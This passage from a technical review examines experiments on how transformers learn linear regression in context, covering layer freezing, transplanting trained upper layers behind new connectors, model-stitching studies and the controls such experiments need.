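| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Tuning the first ten layers gave higher accuracy than tuning the last ten, by 35.5 points for word types and 23.9 points for binary numbers. The adapters were the same size in both cases, so the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the difference.

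The decodability figures are weaker evidence than they look. Han and colleagues measured decodability in layers that come before layers 23 to 32, so tuning those later layers could not have changed it, and the values in the first and third rows had to be identical. Accuracy on binary numbers rose by 40 points with no change in decodability, so the later layers also had a lot of room for improvement.

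Better encoding of the task can't be the whole reason why tuning the early layers worked. Naming the task in the prompt made the tasks slightly easier to decode than early tuning did, but accuracy on word types reached only 34.4%, about half the figure for early tuning. Han and colleagues caution that decodability may be inflated when the task is named, since prompts that name different tasks also contain different words. Even so, the model had been told the task and still performed far worse than the one with tuned early layers.

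Early layers may also have an advantage unrelated to task encoding. A change in layer 5 can affect all 27 layers that follow, whereas a change in layer 28 can affect only four. Tuning layers 16 to 25 would help to separate these explanations. Those layers come after both measuring points, so tuning them can't improve the measured encoding, but it can still affect several later layers. If it were as effective as tuning the first ten layers, that would be evidence against the task-encoding explanation.

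Han and colleagues also trained a small 12-layer transformer on linear regression with 16 inputs. Only four inputs matter in each sequence. They form one of four fixed, non-overlapping groups, and the network has to infer which one from the examples. From layer 5 onwards, activations from sequences with different groups formed separate clusters. Replacing a sequence's layer-5 activation with the average for a different group increased the error, while using the average for its own group reduced it. The network had therefore identified the relevant inputs from the examples by layer 5, and its later layers depended on the result. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so a full set of freeze-and-retrain runs on networks of this size would be practical.

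This division of work differs from the one Guo and colleagues propose. Inferring which task the examples illustrate is already a form of learning from them, and in Han and colleagues' account much of this inference happens before the upper layers. Both accounts could be true of one network if the first few layers prepared features, the middle layers inferred the task and the last layers applied it. But a network frozen up to layer 15 of 32 would then keep part of the learning step along with the features, and new upper layers could succeed without learning that part.

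## Transplanting trained upper layers onto new lower layers

Freezing the lower layers and retraining the rest discards the original upper layers, which supposedly do the learning. A transplant instead takes those upper layers from the trained network, holds their weights fixed and trains new lower layers beneath them. If the upper layers then solve a regression problem that doesn't involve Φ*, their learning step works on features from another source, as the reuse claim says. Guo and colleagues ran this experiment, which they call pasting, on one of their transformers and later repeated it on a second.

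### The format problem

Layer 5 of a trained network has only ever received the output of layer 4, a vector of 256 numbers per token. Training has determined where the feature values sit in that vector, their scale, and what else the vector contains. A raw input of 20 numbers has none of this structure.

A mismatch between lower and upper layers can hide information that is still present. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) disabled early blocks of TabICL, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its input. In one set of these tests, the activations still contained information about the classes, but the later layers could not use it.

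Transplants without an adapter have the same problem. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compared two versions of a French text encoder, one of which was trained for part of the time to predict the next word instead of filling in missing ones. Copying groups of layers from this version into the other recovered at most 35% of the difference in performance. Copying the low layers produced worse representations than those of either original, which the paper attributes to co-adaptation with the layers above.

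Guo and colleagues trained a connector, a small new layer that converts the raw tokens into something the frozen layers can use. If they had attached raw inputs directly to layer 5 and the network had failed, the cause could have been either the input format or the lack of a general learning step.

### Layers 5 to 12 on a plain linear task

Guo and colleagues chose a network that they had trained with a three-layer feature map, 20 features and noise of 0.1. Φ* has as many outputs as inputs in this setting, so a linear task on the raw inputs has the same number of features as the original task. The probe had recovered the features best after layer 4, so they kept layers 5 to 12 and the original readout, and discarded everything before them. The new labels are

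yᵢ = w·xᵢ + σzᵢ,

with a fresh w for every sequence and the same noise level as before. They then trained only the connector, with the same objective and the same training method as for the original network.

The squaring task from the first section shows how a transplant can fail. Suppose a network has learned to find the unknown multiple of x², and its upper layers now receive x instead. In the sequence −1, −3, 2, 6, 3, the multiple is 3 and the missing label is 9. Least squares gives the correct multiple, (3 + 12)/(1 + 4) = 3. But squares are never negative, so the original network could have ignored the signs of its features without affecting its training error. It would then fit (−3 + 12)/5 = 1.8 on the new sequence and predict 5.4. Guo and colleagues' upper layers were trained on similar features. The leaky ReLU shrinks negative values by a factor of 100, so almost all the features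 were positive or close to zero.

They tried three connectors.

| Connector | At an x-token | At a label token | Trained weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | W applied to x and a zero | W applied to zeros and y | 5,376 | Useful but suboptimal |
| Linear with copy | W applied to x and a zero | W applied to x and y | 5,376 | Slightly better than linear, still suboptimal |
| One transformer block | The raw x, then attention and a feed-forward step | The raw y, then attention and a feed-forward step | About 0.8 million | Near-optimal |

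The linear connector multiplies each token by a 256 × 21 matrix W. It can rotate and rescale the inputs, but it can't move information between tokens, so the frozen layers have to bring each x together with its label. The second connector uses a matrix of the same size, but the experimenters have already placed a copy of x next to y in the label token, which imitates the output of the lower layers in Theorem 1.

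The third connector is a linear read-in followed by a complete transformer block. The block's attention step can do the copying, and its feed-forward step can compute nonlinear functions. Guo and colleagues initialized the block with either the old layer 4's weights or random weights. The choice made no difference to the results, so the connector's success doesn't depend on what the old layer had learned.

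Only the block connector gave a near-optimal result, and it is much larger than the linear connectors. A GPT-2-style block of width 256 has about 12 · 256² weights, or 0.8 million, a third of them in attention and the rest in the feed-forward step. That is nearly 150 times as many as either linear connector has, and an eighth of the 6.3 million in the eight frozen layers.

### The trivial level of 1.01

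For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on the new task. Its error stayed at about 1.01, which they call the trivial level. Always predicting zero gives the same error when the signal w·x has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, so the network had in effect learned nothing from the examples.

The paper doesn't state the scaling behind this figure. With 20 standard normal inputs and weights of variance 1, as in the rest of the experiments, the signal would have variance 20 and the trivial level would be 20.01. Giving the weights a variance of 1/20 would produce 1.01, and so would rescaling each input to length one. Dividing the final error by 20 would give 1.0005, because it would also shrink the noise. Anyone reproducing the experiment has to choose a scaling, and rescaling the inputs would make the test slightly easier because the frozen layers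 were trained on features of length one.

"Near-optimal" here means close to the best possible error, which, with weights of variance 1/20, falls from 1.01 without examples to about 0.52 after 10 examples and 0.02 after 40. A single gradient step from zero, with the best fixed step size, would leave an error of about 0.36 after 40 examples, so the frozen layers and the connector together must do much more than one such step.

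Guo and colleagues attribute this failure to the input format, using the heuristic argument from the theory section that one attention layer can't easily combine an input and a label from separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer networks provide some independent support. These networks performed one gradient step on this format, but they took about ten times as long to train. Training failed when both layers used linear attention and worked once the first layer used softmax.

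A two-layer transformer would be a useful second baseline for the transplant. If it also performed only one gradient step, its error of about 0.36 would show how low an error a block connector could reach with only one trained layer.

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network trained with noise of 0.5 and report mostly the same outcome. This adds a second trained network to the evidence, but the test is less demanding. With this much noise, the trivial level is 1.25 and the best possible error after 40 examples is about 0.43, so an ideal learner improves on the trivial one by a factor of three, compared with about 50 when the noise is 0.1.

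### Why the linear connectors fall short

The formulas that Guo and colleagues give imply more ordinary explanations for the copying connector's shortfall than a flaw in the interface claim. The shortfall might look like evidence against that claim because the connector supplies feature-label pairs.

GPT-2-style layers rescale each activation vector to a standard size before they process it. With the plain linear connector, a label token contains only y multiplied by a fixed vector, so labels of 0.3 and 3 become identical after rescaling. The first frozen attention step would receive the sign of each label but not its size. Later steps could recover the size, because the first one adds something of known magnitude to the residual stream, but this would use up part of a layer on work that the original network didn't have to do.

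A constant vector added to every token would prevent this, because the rescaling would preserve the label's size relative to the constant. The printed formulas for the linear connectors include neither a constant nor position vectors. GPT-2 code usually adds position vectors at the input, so the runs may have had them. If they didn't, the frozen layers would also have had trouble matching each input to the label that follows it.

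The missing constant also matters because leaky ReLU features are mostly positive and so have a large average. By a rough calculation, a fixed vector accounts for about 60% of the mean square of the three-layer map's features. The frozen layers had always received this component, which the transformer block can supply but a matrix applied to mean-zero inputs can't.

Both linear connectors also use the same matrix W for x-tokens and label tokens. In the copying connector, x therefore has to occupy the same directions in a label token as in an x-token. It does in the hand-built network in Theorem 1, but a trained network may store its features in different directions in the two kinds of token.

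Testing a slightly larger linear connector would settle most of this. The connector would have one matrix and one constant for each kind of token, plus position vectors, but it still could not move information between tokens or compute anything nonlinear. If it came close to the optimum with the copied inputs, that would support the interface claim, at least for this task. If it remained clearly worse than the block, the block must be supplying something beyond pairs in the right format.

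The two linear connectors differed only slightly in performance, although the plain one never puts x and y in the same token. Its error was still far enough below the trivial level for Guo and colleagues to call the performance reasonable. Only the frozen layers could have combined x and y, so layers 5 to 12 do at least some of the pairing as well as the regression. This agrees with the probes that found the features at label tokens only from layer 5 or 6.

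### What the near-optimal result supports

Guo and colleagues conclude that the upper layers carry out most of the in-context learning and can do so in "(nearly-)isolation" from the lower ones. The result supports the reuse claim for one similar task. The features in plain linear regression have a different distribution, including negative values, and the frozen weights still produced good predictions from them. A learning step that depended heavily on the particular correlations among the outputs of Φ* would probably have failed.

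However, the new task has the same number of features, number of examples, noise level and normal distribution of weights as the old one. One could test a wider claim by changing these one at a time, perhaps starting with the noise level. The ridge penalty should be 25 times larger at noise 0.5 than at noise 0.1. If the stack trained at noise 0.1 had the smaller penalty built in, its error on the noisier data after 40 examples would be about 0.50 instead of 0.43. A stack that estimated the noise from the examples would come closer to 0.43. The connector should stay as trained at noise 0.1, because retraining it could compensate for the wrong penalty by rescaling the inputs.

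The result leaves the interface claim open, because a transplant replaces everything that the upper layers received in their original network.

The one-layer baseline shows that the block connector can't solve the task without the frozen layers, but it doesn't show that those layers needed to have been trained. The connector learns to work with whatever layers follow it, and any eight additional layers, even untrained ones, would give it many operations to use.

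### Random upper layers

Guo and colleagues do not report a run with a frozen random stack in place of layers 5 to 12, which is the most serious omission. It is hard to guess whether such a stack would do well, because the existing evidence is mixed.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the embedding layers. These networks could still do modular arithmetic, decimal addition and in-context associative recall, where the input lists pairs of items and the network must return the partner of a given item. Recall requires the network to compare a query with earlier examples, so frozen random attention can support at least a simple form of learning from context.

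*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) reports the control missing here, but on a different task. The experimenters froze GPT-2, a language model trained on text, and trained small networks before and after it to turn bit strings into its input vectors and its outputs into labels. In the clearest test, each sequence had 100 labelled strings. The first 20 labels were random, and each later string had the same label as the most similar earlier string. The frozen GPT-2 labelled the last 80 almost perfectly, while a transformer of the same size with random weights did little better than chance.

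Another advantage of that design over the block connector is that the new networks process each token separately, so only the frozen layers can compare examples. Some of GPT-2's attention heads did attend to the label of the nearest string. The control also guards against reading too much into moderate success. On conjunctions, where the label is 1 only if certain bits have certain values, the frozen GPT-2 did much better than the random network but well short of transformers trained on the task.

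For Guo and colleagues' transplant, the random stack should have eight layers and the same three connectors, each trained for as long as before. If its error stayed near 1.01 with the block connector, the trained weights would be necessary. An error of about 0.36 would mean that the connector and a random stack can perform something like one gradient step, and only the further drop to about 0.02 could be attributed to the trained layers.

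A freshly initialised stack differs from a trained one in both the size and the arrangement of its weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a study of language models first trained on abstract data, separates these two factors by shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their structure. It concludes that the benefit of the pretraining comes from the precise structure of the weights. A transplant experiment should also include a shuffled stack as a control, because a random stack with small weights might fail only because its layers have so little effect.

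### Upper layers trained on another task

Even if random layers failed, the trained ones might succeed for a reason other than having learned regression. Training on almost any task with examples in the input could produce attention that finds the previous token or compares one input with another, and a connector might combine these operations to perform regression.

Transplanting upper layers trained on other tasks would show how specific the skill is. One donor could be a network of the same size trained on regression with fixed weights, like Akyürek and colleagues' control network, which had nothing to learn from the examples. Another could be a network that learns from examples but not by regression, such as by copying the label of the nearest earlier input. If layers 5 to 12 of these networks did as well behind the block connector as those of the original network, the transplant would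 no longer be evidence of a linear-regression module.

A third donor, a 12-layer network trained directly on plain linear regression, would provide the benchmark for a successful transplant. If the experimenter puts this network's own layers 5 to 12 behind a new connector, any error above that of the intact network comes from co-adaptation or a poor connector. This is the equivalent of Yosinski and colleagues' self-transfer control. Without it, the experimenter cannot tell whether a shortfall in the original transplant comes from specialisation for Φ*.

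### Every split layer

Guo and colleagues cut the network at one place, which they chose from the probe curve. Success there is consistent with a clean division of the work after layer 4, but the same connector might work just as well after layer 2 or layer 7.

Running the transplant at every layer would test this. If the network computes Φ* first and learns afterwards, a stack that starts at layer 2 or 3 still includes some of the layers that compute Φ*. The connector would have to compensate for them, so the error should be higher. A stack that starts at layer 9 or 10 is missing some of the learning steps, so its error should also be higher. The lowest error would be somewhere in between. A flat curve would suggest that the connector can adapt to almost any part of the trained network. Since later splits leave fewer frozen layers, each stack needs a random stack of equal length for comparison.

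In the conference version, Guo and colleagues used probes and found signs that, with feature maps of 8 to 16 layers, the network stops computing features at layer 7 and starts the regression at layer 8. When Φ* was a simple function of each coordinate, the features were ready within two layers and the copying took place in layers 4 to 6. If the probes locate a real division, the best split for a transplant should be later in the first kind of network than in the second. Because the second kind has a gap between the feature layers and the copying layers, transplants there would also show whether the frozen stack must include the copying layers.

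*Represented but misread* (2026) ran such a sweep on language models, combining the lower layers of a model before fine-tuning with the upper layers of the same model after it, and the reverse. The hybrids needed no connector because both versions had started from the same weights. Each hybrid was scored on how well it judged summaries of textbook material. For OLMo 2, the original model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned one −0.50. Replacing only the first 6 layers of the original with fine-tuned ones lowered its score to −0.48.

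Moving the split layer in finer steps showed that the change built up gradually, over layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2 and layers 3 to 8 in a second model, Apertus, which a single split could not have shown. One hybrid scored +0.73, better than either version it came from, so the result at one split layer can be unrepresentative in either direction.

### Lower layers from a network with another feature map

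The raw x is a convenient source of new features, but the lower layers of a trained network don't produce it. A closer test of the reuse claim would use two networks, A and B, trained on different feature maps, and run inputs from B's task through B's layers 1 to 4 and then A's layers 5 to 12.

Joining B's lower layers directly to A's upper layers would probably fail simply because separately trained networks need not store their features in the same directions. A linear connector could correct for this, using a 256 by 256 matrix (about 66,000 weights) applied to each token separately. If the combined network came close to B's ridge error, B's layers would have computed the features and A's layers would have learned from them, with the connector only converting one network's representation to the other's. That would be considerably stronger evidence than the block connector gives.

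The connector itself might improve or worsen performance. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore compares its combined image models with self-stitched controls. Here, the control would join model A's own lower and upper layers through the same kind of connector.

One could also avoid the connector by making B from A, as *Represented but misread* does. Training A further on the second feature map may keep the formats of the two versions compatible. Swapping their lower layers at every possible split would then show which layers hold the knowledge of each Φ*. If the division is clean, replacing the layers below some point should switch the network from one task to the other with almost no loss of performance, and replacing the layers above it should change very little. A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because the further training might have changed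 the format as well as the features.

### Later transplants

Later work on in-context learners has moved layers between models in other ways. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) defines a transplant into the middle of a network. It takes a model that can perform a family of tasks from information in its context and replaces a range of its layers with the corresponding layers of a model trained on one of those tasks, again without a connector. *RepICL* (2026) has the practical goal of reusing a single in-context predictor for inputs from different representation spaces.

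*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) copies only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights of a pretrained model into a new one, leaves the rest random and then trains the whole network on a new task. These partial transfers often worked better than copying everything, and the attention weights transferred most consistently. As in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments on BERT, nothing was frozen, so the results show only which weights make a good starting point.

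In Theorem 1's construction, the layers that run the regression use attention alone. A frozen transplant could test whether Guo and colleagues' trained layers do too. If they do, deleting the feed-forward blocks from layers 5 to 12 and retraining the connector should still give a near-optimal error. The connector needs retraining because deleting the blocks also changes the scale of the activations, which a connector might correct for.

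## How much the newly trained connecting layer can do by itself

Guo and colleagues' transplant came near the optimum only when the connector was a whole transformer block, and that block and the frozen layers after it produced the low error together. The connector might do part of the regression itself. It might also send the frozen layers activations that they never received in their original network, which could make them compute something they never computed there. Most of the evidence on how much each part contributes comes from image classifiers, on which researchers have run similar experiments since 2015.

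### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. Both parts stay frozen, and only the connector between them trains. If the combined network is about as accurate as the intact receiver, researchers usually conclude that the two networks hold similar information at the layers where they were cut. Guo and colleagues' transplant has no sender, so its connector works directly on the raw tokens.

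Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, using a 1×1 convolution as the connector. It multiplies the activations at every position of an image by the same matrix, much as a linear connector does with the tokens of a sequence. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to compare networks of the same architecture at corresponding layers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) report in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that, in this and related work, networks trained on the same task under different settings could be stitched with very little loss of accuracy.

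Bansal and colleagues chose a simple connector because of its limited expressive power. They argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail the test. Other experiments raised doubts about this, and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) then showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks representing very different information can pass it.

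### Distant layers stitch too well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs and, unlike Bansal and colleagues, joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They expected each layer to match one or two others at a similar depth.

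Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper. Activations from near the end of one network worked well near the start of another, whose layers then processed them a second time. Stitching from an early layer to a late one did not work well.

As a control, the experimenters repeated the stitching with untrained networks. Accuracy was mostly low, so the connector could not classify the images by itself. Accuracy was sometimes high with only a few untrained layers, because the connector could compensate for them. An untrained-layer control is therefore weaker when it contains fewer layers.

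Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The sender's late layers may still hold enough information for the receiver, which for this task needs only the class of the image. Alternatively, the connector may produce activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but still lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they trained other connectors to match the receiver's own activations and compared their outputs with those of the ordinary connectors. The ordinary connectors' outputs were usually further from the receiver's activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the researchers expected, so they left the question open.

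### Training on the task or on the activations

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights, and fitted linear connectors with a constant term in two ways. Task-loss matching trains the connector to reduce the combined network's classification error. Direct matching uses linear regression to bring the connector's output as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same images, without using class labels.

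They then tested whether they could use the stitched networks' accuracy to identify corresponding layers. If so, each layer should match itself best within a single network, and its counterpart best between two networks of the same architecture.

| Layers correctly identified in Balogh and Jelasity | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% | 12.5% |
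| Same network, vision transformer | 24% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Different networks, ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% | 12.5% |
| Different networks, vision transformer | 10% | 12% | 8.3% |

The scores of 100% are unremarkable, because a connector between a layer and itself only has to leave the activations unchanged. The failures of task-loss matching are more surprising, since its training started from the directly matched connector. Between different networks, direct matching did clearly better for ResNet-18 but scored close to chance for the vision transformers. The case for direct matching is therefore weaker for transformers, the architecture that matters here.

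Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. The detectors could usually distinguish the outputs of task-trained connectors from the receiver's own activations, often perfectly. Sometimes they could do so even when the connector joined a layer to itself. But when direct matching produced an accurate network, the detectors classified its activations as normal.

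The connectors that Hernandez and colleagues trained by direct matching never reached high accuracy, even with 30 passes through the data instead of the usual four. They suggest that only some directions in the activations matter for the task, and that training a connector without the task doesn't identify them. Suppose that in a regression network the label y accounts for 1% of the variance of the activations, and the frozen later layers use only that 1%. A connector that reproduced everything except y would have a matching error of only 1%, but the frozen layers could learn nothing from the examples.

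### Networks that rely on different information

Smith and colleagues tested stitching on networks whose sources of information they controlled. Their first receiver was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. One sender was trained only on plain patches of colour. When Smith and colleagues trained the connector on images in which each digit had its own background colour, the combined network was more accurate than the receiver alone at every layer they tried.

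The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so they removed the digits. This time the receiver had trained on greyscale digits, with an accuracy of 99.0%, and the connector trained on plain colour patches, each labelled with a digit. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer. Random noise also worked in place of the sender. They drew one random vector for each class and made 6,000 noisy copies of it.

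The same happened with a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, which had an accuracy of 76.1%. With clustered noise as input, accuracy was under 5% when the connector came before either of the first two blocks, 96.6% before the third and 100% from there on. A connector joining a digit classifier to itself could even make it call every 7 an 8, every 8 a 9 and so on, particularly in the later layers.

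Smith and colleagues' explanation is that the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, and the connector only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the required answer. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. Some combinations of networks failed. Stitching a network trained on images with misleading textures into the ImageNet network gave at most 49.2% accuracy.

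This objection applies only partly to in-context regression. In the image tasks, the right answer for each cluster stays the same throughout training, so the connector can store it in its weights. In Guo and colleagues' task, the weight vector w changes with every sequence, which changes the right answer for a given x. A linear connector that processes each token separately has no access to w, so any learning from the examples must happen in the frozen layers. With a block connector, some of that learning could happen in the connector itself.

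Even a linear connector can hide a specialisation, though. Suppose that some frozen layers can regress on two features, but only if both are positive. For inputs between −5 and 5, a connector with a constant term can supply x + 5 and 5 − x, which are always positive. If the unknown multiple is 3, the frozen layers can fit

1.5(x + 5) − 1.5(5 − x) = 3x.

The transplant would work on both positive and negative inputs, even though the frozen layers could not have handled x directly. Guo and colleagues' layers had trained on mostly positive features, so a connector could have adapted its inputs to suit them in a similar way.

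### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a repair that changes the connector's training data. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original. The receiver may still respond very differently to the original and this double. They then train the connector on the doubles, using the receiver's own response to each double as the target. The final test uses ordinary images.

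A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the sender computes |x|, the receiver's own lower layers pass on x, and all training inputs are positive. A connector that copies its input then matches every training target. But −2 is a double of 2, and its target is −2. If both signs are equally common among the doubles, the connector receives 2 with a target of 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Its best output is then 0, which makes the mismatch visible.

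Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of ResNet-18 sender into one receiver, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and averaged the results over three starting points. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network trained with self-supervision, and a network trained on images where the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. With the doubles, agreement fell more sharply the less the sender's training resembled the receiver's, and it quickly dropped to chance for the pixel-trained sender.

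They also added revealing pixels that neither the sender nor the receiver had seen in training. Ordinary connectors learned to use this new cue, which is direct evidence that a linear connector can contribute something found in neither network. Training on the doubles greatly reduced the effect when the targets were the receiver's responses, but made little difference when they were the correct class labels.

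The evidence comes only from image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the method against. Transformers pose a further difficulty, because doubles exist only if the sender has discarded some information. If the residual stream still holds the raw input, two different inputs can't have the same activations, and the method adds little to ordinary stitching.

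### Frozen transformers with trained inputs

Zhong and Andreas's random transformers could recall paired items, but the random network that was compared with GPT-2 could barely find the most similar earlier string. A random network's performance evidently depends on what the task requires.

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* gives baselines for learning conjunctions of 28 bits from 70 examples. Guessing the more common label is right 69.9% of the time, and copying the label of the nearest earlier input is right 81.3% of the time. A transformer trained on the task reaches 100%. Frozen layers that can only look up similar examples would therefore seem moderately good at learning conjunctions.

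The same skill would not help in Guo and colleagues' plain linear task. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the nearest earlier input is typically about as far from the new input as the origin is. By a rough calculation, copying that earlier input's label would give an error of about 1.06, slightly worse than the 1.01 from always predicting zero. Random transformers' ability to recall items is therefore no reason to expect them to do well at regression.

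Averaging is more relevant. If a random stack has small weights, its attention scores are all close to zero, so each position gives nearly equal weight to every token it can attend to. A block connector could bring each input together with its label and approximate their products in its feed-forward step. The random layers would then average these products, which is most of the computation in one gradient step. The result still has to be multiplied by the new input, and it is unclear whether random feed-forward blocks could do that accurately. With a block connector, the random-upper-layer control could plausibly get below 1.01 in this way.

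*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing the sender with a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning. This would suit the transplant between two networks trained on different feature maps. Random lower layers would probably preserve the raw inputs, but a linear connector could not compute the nonlinear features from them. If the error stayed low, the supposed learning layers must be able to compute features too.

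An experimenter could run all four combinations of trained and random layers below and above the connector. For each combination, the connector should train from scratch for the same length of time. If the connector were trained once and reused, the random layers might fail only because they did not match it.

### What happens with unrestricted maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to limit how much a connector can do. It studies a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The method uses an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for an intermediate value of the algorithm. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with the ones from another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network.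 If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, the network passes the test.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
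- The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's intermediate values.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute any intermediate value from them. It can also produce, for each replacement, an activation that leads to the required output. The second condition means that Athanasiadis and colleagues' doubles do not exist.

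The two squaring networks from the section on control experiments illustrate the problem. Only the first uses its stored square, so changing that value affects only the first network's prediction. An experimenter who allows nonlinear maps could instead take the square of the first coordinate as the feature, for positive inputs. Changing this feature from 9 to 16 and converting back turns x from 3 into 4. The second network's prediction then rises just as the first's does, so it passes a test that it should fail. This happens because the map does the squaring, and a linear map could not have produced the same result.

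Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. The first task was to report whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. A small three-layer network learned this almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy on the replacement test dropped in the third layer for the two algorithms that compare the vectors in a pair, which seemed to show where the network held the results of those comparisons. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, and the most flexible of these also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

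They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after text that introduced Juana and Kristi. The algorithm had a single intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. So the nonlinear maps matched the algorithm even to networks that could not do the task, which goes beyond the theorem.

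One reply is that restricted maps remain informative, which Sutter and colleagues partly accept. Their argument doesn't apply to linear maps, which they recommend where there is reason to think the features are linearly encoded. However, they don't formally justify that choice, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Another restriction is to require the maps to generalise. The nonlinear maps scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

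Probes recovered the features linearly in Guo and colleagues' networks, which is a reason to prefer linear maps there. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because these networks have real-valued inputs and outputs and a connector is not an alignment map. But a flexible connector poses the same danger. If it performs the computation that the hypothesis assigns to other layers, a good result is no longer evidence for the hypothesis.

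### Limits for a connector

The connector should begin as a linear map applied to each token. If that isn't enough, the experimenter can add attention without a feed-forward step, and only then try a complete block. Reporting the error at each stage shows how much each addition helps. If adding attention is enough, the connector probably had to pair inputs with labels for the frozen layers, but didn't have to compute nonlinear features for them. The experimenter can also probe the successful connector's output for the sum of the products of inputs and labels. If the sum is there, the connector has started the regression.

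Even a linear connector needs enough data. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) relays a warning that when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, all full-rank representations count as equivalent under invertible linear maps. For a network of width 256, a fit to fewer than 256 activation vectors would therefore prove nothing. Synthetic regression tasks can easily supply enough examples, but small datasets may not.

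A limited connector's failure also needs careful interpretation. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good connector, and note that they trained theirs on ImageNet for only 20 passes with a single learning rate. The shortfall of Guo and colleagues' linear connectors would be more convincing if it persisted across several learning rates and longer training.

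Because the experimenter knows Φ*, the connector can be trained without the regression task. Its input could be Φ*(x) at each x-token and y at each label token, along with the position, and a linear regression would fit its output to the original network's activations after layer 4. If layers 5 to 12 came close to their original error when given the connector's output, the features and labels in a linear format would be enough for them. That would support the interface claim, which an ordinary transplant cannot do.

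The experimenter could then keep the same connector and replace Φ*(x) with the features of another random map, changing the labels to match. No part of the network would have trained on the new features, so a low error would be strong evidence for the reuse claim. A high error would be weaker evidence against it, because direct matching can miss small but important directions. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a compromise called functional latent alignment, which trains the connector to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and at the later layers up to the second-to-last. This gives more weight to the directions that affect later processing, without using the task's labels.

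**Resemblance to the original activations.** Balogh and Jelasity's detectors take a lot of compute, but there is a simpler check. The experimenter can record the mean and covariance of the original activations after layer 4, then measure how far the connector's outputs lie from that mean relative to the usual variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). For genuine activations of width 256, the square of this distance averages 256. If it averaged 2,560 for the connector's outputs, they would typically be about three times as far from the mean as genuine activations.

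A linear connector with few inputs can reach only a small part of the activation space, and a task with negative features may require some unusual activations. The directly matched connector, given the same inputs, shows how far from the original network's activations these two factors can be expected to push a connector. If a task-trained connector departs much further and also has a much lower error, the extra accuracy probably comes from using the frozen layers in a way that the original network did not.

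## Ablating and patching layers in in-context learners

A transplant shows what trained upper layers can do behind a new connector, but not what they did with the activations from their own lower layers. To find that out, an experimenter can change the activations of the original trained network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, and patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different input. Both methods leave the trained weights unchanged and add no new layer that could perform part of the computation.

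### Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching

One of the two squaring networks from the section on control experiments uses the squares it stores. For the sequence 1, 3, 2, 12, 3, its last layer computes a weight of 2.55 from the examples and multiplies it by 9, the stored square of the new input, to predict 22.95.

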